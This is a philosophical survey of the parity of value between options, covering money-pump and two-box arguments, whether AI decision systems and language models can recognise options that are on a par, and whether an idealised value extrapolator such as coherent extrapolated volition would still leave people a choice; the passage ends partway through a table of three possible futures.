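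The rule treats people differently for reasons that can look irrelevant. Suppose a friend with the same tastes holds an offer on the large flat but never had the discount. The friend may take the near flat at full rent, but the woman who had the discount may not, although both now face the same two flats. Gustafsson calls the lost discount a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect her choice because it is gone whichever flat she chooses. He defends "Decision-Tree Separability", the principle that what we can rationally choose depends only on what we can still reach. He adds that the exchange she should regret is the first, because that is when she gave up something she prefers to what she ended up with.

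The complaint about sunk costs is most convincing when someone passes up a better option because of what she has already spent. The woman with the flats doesn't do this, because the large flat is no worse than the near one. So the habit of following the rule does her no harm, but it is harder to show that breaking it would be irrational.

The rule also needs a qualification. If the large flat falls through, she may have to choose between the near flat at full rent and a damp basement. Both are worse than the discounted flat she turned down, but it would be absurd for the rule to forbid both. Past choices should help her decide only between options that would otherwise be permissible.

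### Refusing the first exchange

Gustafsson thinks the mistake is in the first exchange. He argues for a principle of precaution, which says that you shouldn't give up an option if you know you will then have to choose between a slightly worse version of it and something you don't prefer to that version. If she knows that the second offer is coming, she should keep the discounted near flat, because exchanging it can't get her anything better and might leave her with something worse.

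This forbids the first exchange even if she is certain that she would stop at the large flat. Gustafsson had earlier held that the first exchange is irrational only if she goes on to make the second. He gave this up because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what happens later. But she already has an expectation about what she will do, and he allows that such expectations can matter. If she is sure she will keep the large flat, it isn't clear what she would avoid by refusing the first exchange. Gustafsson suspects that this objection appeals to people because they think she would be irrational to change her mind later, which he denies.

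Precaution also makes a better scheme possible for the swindler. Suppose the tenant has the near flat at its usual rent and knows she will receive the following offers in order. Suppose too that the changes in rent in these offers are too small to stop the near flat and the large flat from being on a par.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Near flat at £10 a month more | She receives the second offer |
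| Second | Near flat at £20 a month more | She receives the third offer |
| Third | Large flat at its usual rent | She receives the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Large flat at £10 a month more | She keeps the near flat at its usual rent |

She can work out what to do by starting from the end:

1. At the fourth offer, the two flats are on a par, so she might take either.
2. At the third, precaution requires her to accept. Refusing might leave her with a dearer version of the large flat, and could not get her anything better than the large flat at its usual rent.
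3. At the second, she is therefore choosing between the near flat at £20 more and the large flat, and might take either.
4. At the first, precaution requires her to accept. Refusing might leave her paying £20 more for the near flat, and could not get her anything better than paying £10 more.

So she agrees to pay an extra £10 a month for a flat she could have kept at the old rent by refusing four times. In the two-step version the rules allowed her to lose money, but here precaution requires it. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options a person must prefer one or be indifferent between them.

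Bales and colleagues think this is too much to expect of finite minds, since there are infinitely many possible outcomes to rank. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two things if you compare them. A calculator similarly has a method for working out sums without storing every answer. This answers the worry about finite minds, but it doesn't address the case of someone who has compared two careers carefully and still ranks neither above the other.

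### Sticking to a plan

The obvious way to avoid the loss is to decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then stick to that plan. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and finds problems with all of them. Some require people to act against their preferences. In others, people change their preferences, which suggests that the original ones were at fault. In others, they lose the ability to depart from the plan, but the original problem didn't give them the option of binding themselves in this way. In still others, people care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson doesn't think that having made a plan is a reason to follow it.

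The remaining version, which Gustafsson traces to Rabinowicz, is to follow a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. If she plans to keep the near flat at its usual rent, none of the four offers gives her something she prefers to it, so she refuses them all. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required us to follow plans in this way, his argument for complete preferences would fail. But he can't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan at the fourth offer. Her only reason not to plan on the more expensive large flat was that she could have had the cheaper one, which is no longer available by then.

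He may be right about that. But to avoid the loss, she only has to keep to her plans when she doesn't prefer anything else, and to know that she does this. She can then refuse the third offer because she expects to keep the near flat, not because she thinks it would be irrational to give it up. Gustafsson's argument requires her to take precautions against a choice she knows she won't make, and a defender of parity can reasonably reject that requirement.

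*There are no coherence theorems*, a post about whether advanced artificial agents must satisfy the axioms of decision theory, argues more generally that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions, and that at least one crucial assumption is probably false. A comment on *Why not subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a "Caprice Rule" that lets an agent keep gaps in its preferences without ending up worse off. The agent has to look further ahead than the next trade, but this seems a modest requirement.

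### Two boxes and a dollar

A different problem arises from a single choice. Hare (2010) presents it in *Take the sugar*, and Doody retells it with holidays in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. You regard a skiing holiday and a beach holiday as on a par, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change this. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the skiing voucher and which gets the beach voucher, then puts a dollar in one of the boxes. You know which box has the dollar, but not how the coin landed.

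| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar box | Skiing and a dollar | Beach and a dollar |
| Plain box | Beach | Skiing |

Two attractive principles conflict here:

- What you may choose depends only on the possible prizes and their chances. Both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday, but the dollar box adds a dollar to either, so you must take it.
- You may choose an option if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than the alternative's. On heads, the beach is no worse than skiing and a dollar. On tails, skiing is no worse than the beach and a dollar. So you may take the plain box.

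Hare finds powerful arguments on both sides, but leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which requires you to take the dollar box. On this theory, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one complete ranking that fits your preferences. Suppose skiing is worth 10, the beach 6, and the dollar an extra 0.1. The dollar box is then worth 8.1 on average and the plain box 8. These averages stay the same if we swap the values of the holidays or make them both 8. Whatever values we choose, the dollar box has the higher average, provided a dollar makes each holiday better. If the rankings represent permissible preferences, as in Rabinowicz's model, the dollar box has the higher expected value on every permissible ranking of the two holidays.

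### The case for taking the dollar

One of Hare's arguments for taking the dollar box is that you know of a reason to take it, the dollar, but of no reason to take the plain box. Bales and colleagues reply that the dollar is a reason only if other things are equal, and you know they aren't, because taking the dollar box means giving up a different holiday in the plain one.

They support this with a case in which a charity offers two boxes to someone whose house has burnt down. A coin toss determines what the boxes contain. If it lands heads, the left-hand box has a voucher for casual clothes, the right-hand box has a voucher for a suit shop, and each box also contains a suit. If it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped and there are no suits. The right-hand box has an extra dollar either way. A suit together with casual clothes would be far better than anything else on offer, and only the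 left-hand box might contain both. But if we consider the vouchers, the suit and the dollar separately, the boxes have the same chance of containing each voucher and a suit, and only the right-hand one has the dollar. Anyone who counted reasons in this way would wrongly choose the right-hand box.

This is a good objection to counting reasons one at a time, but not to prospectism, which is based on complete prizes and can imply that you should take the left-hand box. Hare's other argument doesn't rely on counting reasons separately either. Suppose there is only one box, a coin toss determined which holiday it contains, and you may take it with or without a dollar. You should obviously take the dollar. But your chances of each prize are the same as in the original case, so if only the chances matter, you should take the dollar there too.

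Bales and colleagues answer that we take the dollar in the one-box case because it improves whichever holiday is in the box, so the chances are irrelevant. They test this by replacing the coin with a die, so that the single box contains skiing if the die lands on six and the beach otherwise. You should still take the dollar. But if the die decides which holiday goes in the dollar box and the other goes in the plain box, prospectism permits taking either box. They call this mismatch surprising. It doesn't seem very surprising, since the plain box now has a five in six chance of containing skiing and the dollar box only one in six. Someone who may prefer skiing now has a reason to take the plain box.

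Suppose a third box contains skiing on heads and the beach on tails, like the dollar box, but no dollar. The dollar box is better than this box whichever way the coin lands. The third box and the plain box each offer an even chance of the same two holidays, and differ only in which side of the coin goes with which holiday. If that makes them equally good, the dollar box is also better than the plain one. To deny this, you have to say that the third box and the plain box are merely on a par, which is hard to accept if you haven't seen the coin and don't care how it landed.

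### The case that nothing requires it

Against this, Hare points out that if you opened both boxes, you would have no preference between them. You know this beforehand, so it seems permissible to defer to your better-informed self and take either. Miriam Schoenfield has also defended a principle that permits this. Bales and colleagues call their version "Competitiveness" and present it as a natural extension of the rule that you should take an option that is sometimes better than the alternative and always at least as good.

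Doody doubts that the extension is natural. If two boxes are certain to hold equally good prizes, the boxes are interchangeable, so if you may take one, you may take the other. But prizes on a par are not interchangeable, so the same argument doesn't work for them.

Your better-informed self can also give a reason that you can't. If you looked inside and chose the plain box, you could say that you wanted the beach. Before you look, the dollar box is just as likely to contain the beach. If the permissibility of a choice depends partly on your reason for it, as Tenenbaum argues, then a choice that would be permissible with the boxes open might be impermissible with them closed.

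But Doody also shows that prospectism has a more awkward consequence. It can require you to take an option that is certain not to be better than the alternative and might be worse. Here is one way this could happen, with a die in place of the coin:

| Die | Dollar box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Skiing and a dollar | Beach |
| 3 or 4 | Beach and a dollar | Skiing |
| 5 or 6 | Skiing | Skiing and a cent |

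Prospectism requires you to take the dollar box, even though its prize is never better than the plain box's and is worse a third of the time. Both boxes have a two in three chance of skiing and a one in three chance of the beach, but the dollar box is likely to add a dollar, while the plain box might only add a cent. Doody thinks that knowing the plain box isn't worse, and might be better, gives you a compelling reason to choose it.

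This is the strongest objection to requiring people to take the dollar. But the reasoning about the third box still applies, since we can match each prize in the plain box with an equally likely prize in the dollar box that is at least as good. The case for the dollar box seems stronger, because you have to choose before you know which prizes you are comparing. But accepting that case means accepting that you can be required to take a box you know doesn't contain the better prize.

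### Is parity to blame?

Both problems can arise whether or not the options are comparable. It is enough that someone prefers a sweetened option to the same option without the sweetener, but has no preference between either of them and a third. Raz's lawyer-clarinettist meets this condition if her two careers are incomparable. Bales and colleagues explicitly treat parity and incomparability alike. In their example, someone can save either his mother from a flood or his father from an avalanche, and would get free grief counselling only if his mother died. The counselling doesn't settle whom to save, whether the two rescues are on a par or incomparable. Chang holds that practical reason gives no verdict on incomparable options, but someone choosing between them could still trade down.

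The gap could even be purely psychological. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody considers ambivalence, a state of mind that need not involve any belief about how the options compare. He argues that no decision theory for ambivalent people can satisfy all of a handful of constraints, even though each seems plausible.

If "better" is vague, a similar sequence problem arises. It is indeterminate whether each exchange of flats is for the worse, but the two together definitely are. Someone whose preferences are just as indeterminate has no definite reason to refuse either exchange. But Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that incomplete and indeterminate preferences fare differently in the money-pump argument for transitivity, so we can't assume that they always face the same difficulties. The boxes are less of a problem for a defender of vagueness, because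 the dollar box has the higher expected value on every sharpening.

Both problems are easiest to solve under epistemicism. If one flat is better and she doesn't know which, she can estimate how good each is and act on her estimates, which will rank the flats completely. But someone too unsure to form precise estimates would still have gaps in her preferences. And even if a complete ranking makes decisions simpler, that is little evidence that one flat is better.

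The problems count against some rules for acting on parity, such as the rule that you may choose either option whatever you did before. They don't count directly against parity itself because, as Chang says, how two things compare is a separate question from how we should choose between them.

Even if Gustafsson is right that rational preferences must be complete, two options could still be on a par. In Rabinowicz's model, two flats are on a par when some permissible rankings favour one and some the other, and each ranking could be complete. The requirement would rule out incomparability as the model defines it, since that requires permissible rankings with gaps. The woman with the flats would have to prefer one of them or be indifferent, and there might be an exact rent at which her preference changed. She could accept this as a fact about her preferences and still believe that neither flat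 is better and that they are not equally good.

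## Could an AI system recognise options that are on a par?

Many AI systems choose by giving each option a single score and taking the one that scores best. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how this works in a driverless car. At each step, the planning software gives every possible path a weighted score for safety, comfort, progress, energy use and position in the lane, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear how much risk.

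A system that gives each path a single number can't represent two paths as on a par, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the numbers differ at all, the software treats one path as better. If they are equal, it treats the paths as equally good, and the slightest gain in comfort makes one of them better.

A programmer might try to represent parity by ignoring small differences in score. Suppose the legal career scores 70, the better-paid legal career 71 and the musical career 72, and the program counts any two options within five points of each other as on a par. It then places both legal careers on a par with the musical one, as Chang would. But it also places the two legal careers on a par with each other, although one is the same job with better pay. A single score doesn't record whether a small difference comes from a difficult trade-off or from a plain improvement.

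### Options that no other option beats

Engineers can also keep the objectives separate and look for the "Pareto set", which contains every option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Wang gives the example of researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded how many patients died under each policy, how much access varied between regions and how far the organs travelled. Some policies were no better than another on any of these measures, so the researchers could rule them out. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

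This is a sensible way to shorten a list, but it doesn't identify parity, because a Pareto set can contain pairs of other kinds:

- **One option is clearly better.** Wang compares preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. Preventing the Holocaust doesn't dominate the cake, because the cake is better as something to eat.
- **The options are equally good.** A shopper can have three apples and four oranges, or one apple and seven oranges. If an apple is worth exactly one and a half oranges to her, the bundles are equally good, yet neither dominates the other.

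A Pareto set can also leave out an option that is on a par with one of its members. The near flat at its usual rent is on a par with the large flat, but the set excludes it because the same near flat at a lower rent dominates it.

Wang argues that no later step solves this. Adding weights gives the system a single score again, and without them it has only an unranked list. He calls this the "identification problem". He uses "incommensurable" in the broad sense, so the problem covers incomparable options as well as those on a par.

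Measures of a system's hesitation don't show whether two options are on a par. If a system gives each option a 50 per cent chance, the options might be on a par, but they might also be equally good, or the system might be uncertain which is better.

These arguments concern systems that score the options themselves. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, concludes more broadly that AI can't resolve hard choices, because machine learning always needs an objective function, which reduces success at a task to one number. But suppose we train a program on pairs of careers that people have labelled "better", "worse", "equally good" or "on a par". The objective function then measures how often the program gives the right label, not how good the careers are. Such a program could learn to answer "on a par", though it would be hard to find labels we can trust.

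### What people's choices leave out

Developers often train AI systems on records of what people choose. Suppose you choose a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. Wang lists three possible explanations:

- You prefer Lisbon.
- You find the two incommensurable and pick Lisbon arbitrarily.
- You find the choice hard at first, but come to prefer Lisbon after thinking further.

The record is the same in each case, so a system that infers from it that Lisbon is better for you may be wrong.

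Observing a person's choices for longer may not help an AI system recognise parity. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will keep choosing it, just as someone who always preferred it would. If she drifts into tennis, she may play football next time, just as someone who is indifferent might.

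Goodman makes a similar argument against inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's goals from her behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed using it to build beneficial machines that start out uncertain about what people value and learn it by observing their choices. Goodman objects that when options are on a par, there may be no settled preference to discover until the person chooses.

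Perhaps we could look at how people respond to small improvements. If someone chooses each of two equally good holidays half the time, a cheaper flight to Lisbon should make her choose Lisbon every time. But real people are inconsistent, and inverse reinforcement learning usually allows for this. On a common assumption that Goodman mentions, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility:

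P(Lisbon) = e^u(Lisbon) / (e^u(Lisbon) + e^u(Barcelona))

If the two utilities are equal, the chance of choosing Lisbon is 50 per cent. If the cheaper flight adds 0.1 to Lisbon's utility, the chance rises only to about 52.5 per cent. So someone who still often chooses Barcelona might regard the holidays as on a par, or she might slightly prefer Lisbon with the cheaper flight but choose inconsistently. We can't tell which from her choices alone.

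Wang accepts that enough good human-labelled data could in principle teach an AI system to reproduce our responses to hard choices. But he doubts that ordinary people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and he thinks that relying on a few experts instead would be undemocratic.

He may be too pessimistic about indifference. People don't need to know the word "incommensurable" to say that neither holiday is better and that a cheaper flight wouldn't change this. Messerli and Reuter's participants answered questions like this, but their answers didn't rule out uncertainty.

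### Goodman's limit

Goodman also argues that we shouldn't delegate some choices to AI even if we could. His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates. Its designers have to decide what it would mean to treat men and women fairly. One definition requires that men and women have the same chance of a positive outcome, while another requires that men and women with similar characteristics get similar outcomes. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three conditions behind many such definitions are generally incompatible, even if they only have to hold approximately.

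He concludes that certain definitions of fairness are on a par. Only people can commit to one of them, and an AI system can then apply it. He calls handing this decision to AI "unconscionable".

The proof shows that we have to choose between the conditions, but it doesn't rule out that one of them is better. Likewise, two options aren't necessarily on a par just because neither dominates the other. Goodman also appeals to the lack of an agreed definition, but people can disagree about which of two things is better even when one of them is.

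Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply parity to disagreement more directly. Chang developed the idea for a single agent or authority comparing options. Dobbe and colleagues reinterpret it for the many people an AI system affects, whose interests and power differ, and want developers to give these people ways to object while the system is being built and used. By "commitment" they mean a pledge from developers to these people about how the system will operate.

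This is a reasonable proposal for designing AI systems, but it addresses disagreement rather than parity. If tenants want a housing algorithm to put need first and landlords want it to put reliable payment first, each group may think its own policy is better. Parity can also occur without disagreement. Wang imagines that all experts in ethics agree about which values matter and are certain that no exact set of weights is correct. They would then agree that some choices are hard, and a system with one fixed set of weights would fail to recognise those choices as hard.

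It isn't always wrong to delegate a choice between options that are on a par. Goodman accepts Chang's view that lemon sorbet and apple pie can be on a par, but there is nothing unconscionable about letting an app choose your dessert. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that what we ought to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values at stake, not on how much is at stake or whether the decision is personal. But the size of the stakes matters too, since few people would want to settle every hard choice about what to eat or listen to themselves.

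### A fourth verdict

In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in a 2024 collection, Chang argues that machines already make choices for us and will make more of them. She wants to design them to recognise hard choices, rather than restrict them to giving advice. When such a machine compares two options, it would have four possible verdicts instead of three, the fourth being "hard choice". As Wang quotes her, a machine that reaches this verdict "should halt its processing and await human input".

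In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares present AI systems to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor. Medicine may be a good career for the child, but if another career is on a par with it, a child who always does what her parents say gives up the chance to decide for herself. Chang thinks something similar happens when a machine ranks options that are on a par and acts on the ranking.

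The chapter gives another reason for a separate verdict. According to Chang, uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy always permit a machine to toss a coin between options, whereas parity never does. This can't be true of every kind of uncertainty. A doctor who thinks that one drug has an 80 per cent chance of being the better treatment is uncertain, but she shouldn't toss a coin. Chang compares uncertain options to two black boxes, so she may have in mind cases where we know nothing that favours either option.

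Her rule would also require a machine to distinguish parity from ignorance, incomparability and vagueness, and philosophers don't agree about how to do that even for one pair of careers. A machine that couldn't make these distinctions could still refer a case to people whenever neither option seems better and slightly improving one doesn't make it seem better. A hiring committee would probably want to know about such a case whatever the explanation. But the explanation would affect what the committee did next, because more interviews might help if the problem is ignorance but not if the candidates are on a par.

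### The Oxford project

Chang is trying to build systems of this kind with Nick Hawes, a professor of AI and robotics at Oxford. Their project has a grant from a UK government programme on AI safety. *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, lists the project among 20 that received seed grants of up to £200,000.

*The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models. In the part on recruitment, a program compares candidates by criteria people have given it and alerts the hiring committee when it finds a hard choice. The committee then clarifies which values matter most, and its answer affects both the appointment and how the program works afterwards. The team is also making a prototype app in which a language model takes people through their own hard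 choices and prompts them to say what they could commit to. Both Oxford pages set out what the researchers hope to do and report no results.

The recruitment design seems to conflict with Chang's theory, on which a commitment doesn't bind you in future. Suppose the committee chooses a brilliant researcher over a brilliant teacher because it commits to research. If the program now gives research more weight, it may rank the next two candidates without asking, although the committee might have committed to teaching this time. To fit the theory, the program would have to ask the committee whether it still stands by its earlier commitment.

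### Is parity harder for machines than its rivals?

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, argue that parity would make comparing options harder for robots than rival theories do. "Better than" and "equally good" are transitive, so a robot can work them out from facts about each option separately, just as it can tell who is taller from each person's height. Parity is not transitive, so they think the training data would have to record which pairs are on a par. This takes far more data, since 1,000 job candidates form 499,500 pairs.

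Labelling pairs would be laborious, but the problem isn't specific to parity. Incomparability isn't transitive either, nor is indeterminacy about which option is better, so a robot that kept track of them would face the same complication. Epistemicism avoids this complication, but it requires the robot to estimate facts that people can't discover.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that designers can settle hard choices in advance. Suppose two delivery routes, P and R, are on a par, and the designers program a robot always to take P. The robot no longer treats this choice as hard, but it may face a new hard choice between P and a slightly improved version of R. It could stop and phone its owner, but that would make it less autonomous. They suggest looking more closely at a simpler approach, in which the robot treats both routes as good enough and tosses a coin. This seems sensible for delivery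 routes.

### Several sets of weights

Wang proposes an AI system that contains several reward models, each of which scores options with slightly different weights. If all the models put the same option first, the system prefers it, and if they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. The proposal uses Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one, and it doesn't require anyone to label pairs.

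Suppose Lisbon scores 7 for affordability and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 9. A cheaper hotel raises Lisbon's affordability to 7.2. The system contains two models:

| Weight given to affordability | Lisbon | Lisbon with the cheaper hotel | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.20 | 6.32 | 6.00 |
| 40% | 5.80 | 5.88 | 7.00 |

Both models rank Lisbon with the cheaper hotel above Lisbon without it. Their rankings differ on whether Lisbon is better than Barcelona, with or without the cheaper hotel. So the system passes the small-improvement test and still recognises a plain improvement, which the program that ignored small differences could not do. It also needs only scores for each city, not a label for each pair, which largely answers Laitinen and Sahlgren's worry about data.

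The design has trouble recognising equality. When there are two objectives, models that weight them differently will all give two options the same overall score only if the options score the same on each objective. Chang thinks that coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate might be exactly equally good. If they scored differently for strength and sweetness, Wang's system could never judge them equal.

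A more serious problem is that someone has to decide which weights are permissible before the system can find any hard choices. If the second model gave affordability 55 per cent instead of 40, Lisbon would score 6.10 and Barcelona 6.25, and the choice would still be hard. At 59 per cent, Lisbon would score 6.18 and Barcelona 6.05, and the system would rank Lisbon above Barcelona. Wang's experts, who agree that no single set of weights is correct, would still have to agree on a range.

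Disagreement between the models can also be interpreted in more than one way. In robust optimisation, engineers already use ranges of weights when they don't know which weights are right. Wang says his proposal differs because it assumes that there is no single correct set of weights. But a system of either kind could contain the same models and produce the same disagreement. Wang rejected measures of hesitation because they can't separate incommensurability from uncertainty, and disagreement between models can't do so either unless we already know why the designers included each model. A defender of vagueness could also adopt the system, as with Hájek and Rabinowicz's model.

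The proposal therefore gives a machine a way to apply people's judgements about which trade-offs are permissible, and to report when those judgements don't settle a choice. That would be useful even if the machine can't tell parity from its rivals. Wang offers it as a conceptual exploration, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### Must a machine recognise hard choices?

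Wang thinks Goodman and Chang are right to raise the problem, but he objects that they don't say which kinds of AI they mean, that Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning, and that they offer no constructive proposal. The last objection is a little unfair to Chang. She suggests that a machine should stop and refer the choice to people when options are on a par, which is a proposal even if it leaves open how the machine would detect parity.

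Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and that no existing AI responds to reasons. A program may always avoid a path that risks killing a pedestrian, but Wang thinks it doesn't do so for a human driver's reason. Even if he is right, this doesn't seem to matter much for recognising parity. A thermometer can measure how cold a room is without feeling cold, and a program might likewise identify that two careers are on a par for someone without having any reason to pursue either.

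Wang's best criticism is that Chang assumes machines that choose for us must recognise hard choices. We have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions without requiring this. Wang thinks the issue is more pressing for AI systems because they often have a wider range of tasks and less supervision.

Wang also points out that referring choices to people sometimes defeats the purpose of automation. A driverless car might face many hard choices on a single journey. If it handed each one to the passenger, it would be useless as a driverless car, and dangerous if the passenger had only a second to respond. He expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Referral works better where choices are infrequent and there is time to think, as in recruitment.

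The liver example suggests a compromise. People can compare whole policies at leisure and choose one, and a computer can then use that policy to rank patients whenever an organ becomes available. Carmakers or regulators could likewise choose between ways of distributing risk on the road. The car would still not recognise hard choices, but people would have considered the trade-off before it had to act.

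### Language models

A language model such as ChatGPT will readily describe a choice as hard and explain what favours each option. Wang accepts this, and grants that his argument about optimisation may not apply directly, because a language model predicts text and doesn't score real holidays. But he thinks that when the model recommends Lisbon, it is playing the part of someone who makes a choice. He adds that the studies he reviews, which treat language models as decision-makers, don't separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

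If so, these studies leave it open whether a language model could recognise parity. A model doesn't need to want a holiday itself to recognise that your options are on a par, just as a friend can advise you without going with you. It does need to give accurate verdicts and make recommendations that fit them.

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) found that AI models rated some dilemmas as hard but usually chose the same option in them. In April 2025 they gave three kinds of dilemma to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2, and ran each model 15 times. In one "tragic" dilemma, the head of a company can afford to improve either factory safety or environmental protection, but not both. The models rated such dilemmas much harder than choices between a moral value and profit, with average difficulty scores of 4.69 and 2.30. Yet they chose the first option, such as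 factory safety, in 52 of 60 trials. Hubbard and colleagues say that people split roughly evenly in these dilemmas, and suggest that parity could explain why.

The result is a good reason not to take a model's report of difficulty at face value, but it doesn't show that the models failed to recognise parity. Factory safety may be more important, and someone who had committed to it would also choose it every time. The models may also have favoured whichever option came first. In dilemmas with no moral value at stake, they chose the first option 26 times and the second 3 times, and were otherwise neutral.

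*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports on eight models that had to choose between conflicting values, with each conflict worded in five ways. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in 57 to 69 per cent of cases. At least three agreed in every case, which the paper presents as evidence of stable preferences. But if only two answers were possible, at least three of the five had to agree whatever the model preferred. The changes of answer don't show parity either, because a model could also change its answer if the options were equal or if it was unreliable.

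Neither study used small improvements. Researchers who do use them would need to give the model separate answers for "equally good", "neither is better" and "I can't tell", and vary the order and wording. They should also avoid comparing Mozart with Michelangelo, or lawyers with clarinettists, because a model could have learned what to say about those from philosophy books.

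## Would an idealised value extrapolator still face a real choice?

Today's AI systems learn what people value from hand-set weights, labels and past choices, all of which can mislead. A value extrapolator is a hypothetical AI that would instead work out what people would value if they were better informed and more reflective, and act on that. It should be able to settle hard choices if they are hard only because we know too little or haven't thought for long enough, but knowing more may not help if some options are on a par.

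### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004). It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A doesn't help him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

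The proposal extends this idea to everyone alive. An AI would predict what people would want under four conditions:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
- They think faster, which also covers thinking for longer and more cleverly.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by this once his hatred faded, the AI leaves the killing out.
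- They have grown up further together, arguing with and influencing one another instead of reflecting alone.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree, or "cohere". The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

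Extrapolation may not produce a single answer. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not you gave him a banana. He uses "spread" for unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Where humanity's future has a lot of spread, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". It should never force an answer when its method doesn't yield one. An early version that met too much spread and muddle would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely.

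Yudkowsky expected the essay to go out of date quickly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia-style account, presents the idea as something to try with a second advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right the first time. It illustrates partial agreement with a case where nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

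Neither text discusses parity, which concerns how the options compare, whereas spread concerns what people would want. If chess and gardening are on a par for you, but your temperament makes it certain that you would take up chess, there is parity without spread. An extrapolator that left options open only where it found spread would choose chess for you, even though your values had left you a choice.

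### Could more knowledge and reflection remove parity?

Some choices that now seem to involve parity would certainly turn out not to. The student choosing between law and philosophy might learn that most philosophy departments are about to close, or realise after thinking for a month that she cares much less about money than she had assumed. An extrapolator could find out such things for everyone, and might settle many choices that people now find hard.

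If two careers really are on a par, even an omniscient judge would find them so. *Hard Choices* accepts that people facing a hard choice are usually ignorant of something, but denies that their ignorance is what makes the choice hard.

Becoming more like the person you wish you were, by contrast, can change what you care about. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but who would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. The nicer person would be choosing for different reasons, so his move doesn't show that either American city was better than the other. Idealisation can also increase spread, since someone who is unsure what kind of person to become will be unsure about many other decisions.

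Extrapolating over a long period adds a further complication. At one point Yudkowsky describes the result as an approximation to what you would think after growing up for fifty years. In that time, the student would presumably commit to one career, and her final preference would partly reflect that commitment. If the AI then reported that she would prefer philosophy, it would be presenting the result of a choice as a discovery about the two careers.

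What an extrapolator could do with full information depends on why the options were hard to compare.

| Explanation of the hard choice | What the extrapolator finds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One option is better, or they are equally good | Choose the better one, or either if they are equal |
| Vagueness | "Better" holds on some sharpenings and not on others | Perhaps adopt one of the sharpenings |
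| Incomparability | No positive relation holds between the options | Pick one |
| Parity | The options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good | Nothing that the values settle: they leave a choice |

The first two rows of the table are simplifications. An epistemicist might think that some facts about value are unknowable to any finite mind, in which case even the extrapolator would have to guess. Chang and Broome disagree about whether we may always settle a vague case by stipulation.

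The extrapolator has an answer to find only on the ignorance account. On the other three accounts, people's values don't settle what to do, even when the AI knows everything about them. So if an ideal extrapolator would still face a choice, that isn't evidence for parity in particular. Chang adds a view about how people can settle the matter, which may affect whether a machine can settle it for them.

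### Three possible futures

Suppose an extrapolator compares three futures for a society by how much people discover in them and how close their communities are. Future F1 scores 9 for discovery and 5 for community, F2 scores 5 and 9, and F3 scores 6 for both. Idealised people agree on these scores and agree that discovery may count for anything from 40 to 60 per cent of the total, with community making up the rest. As in Rabinowicz's model, one future is better than another if it scores higher on every permissible weighting.

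| Weight given to discovery | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

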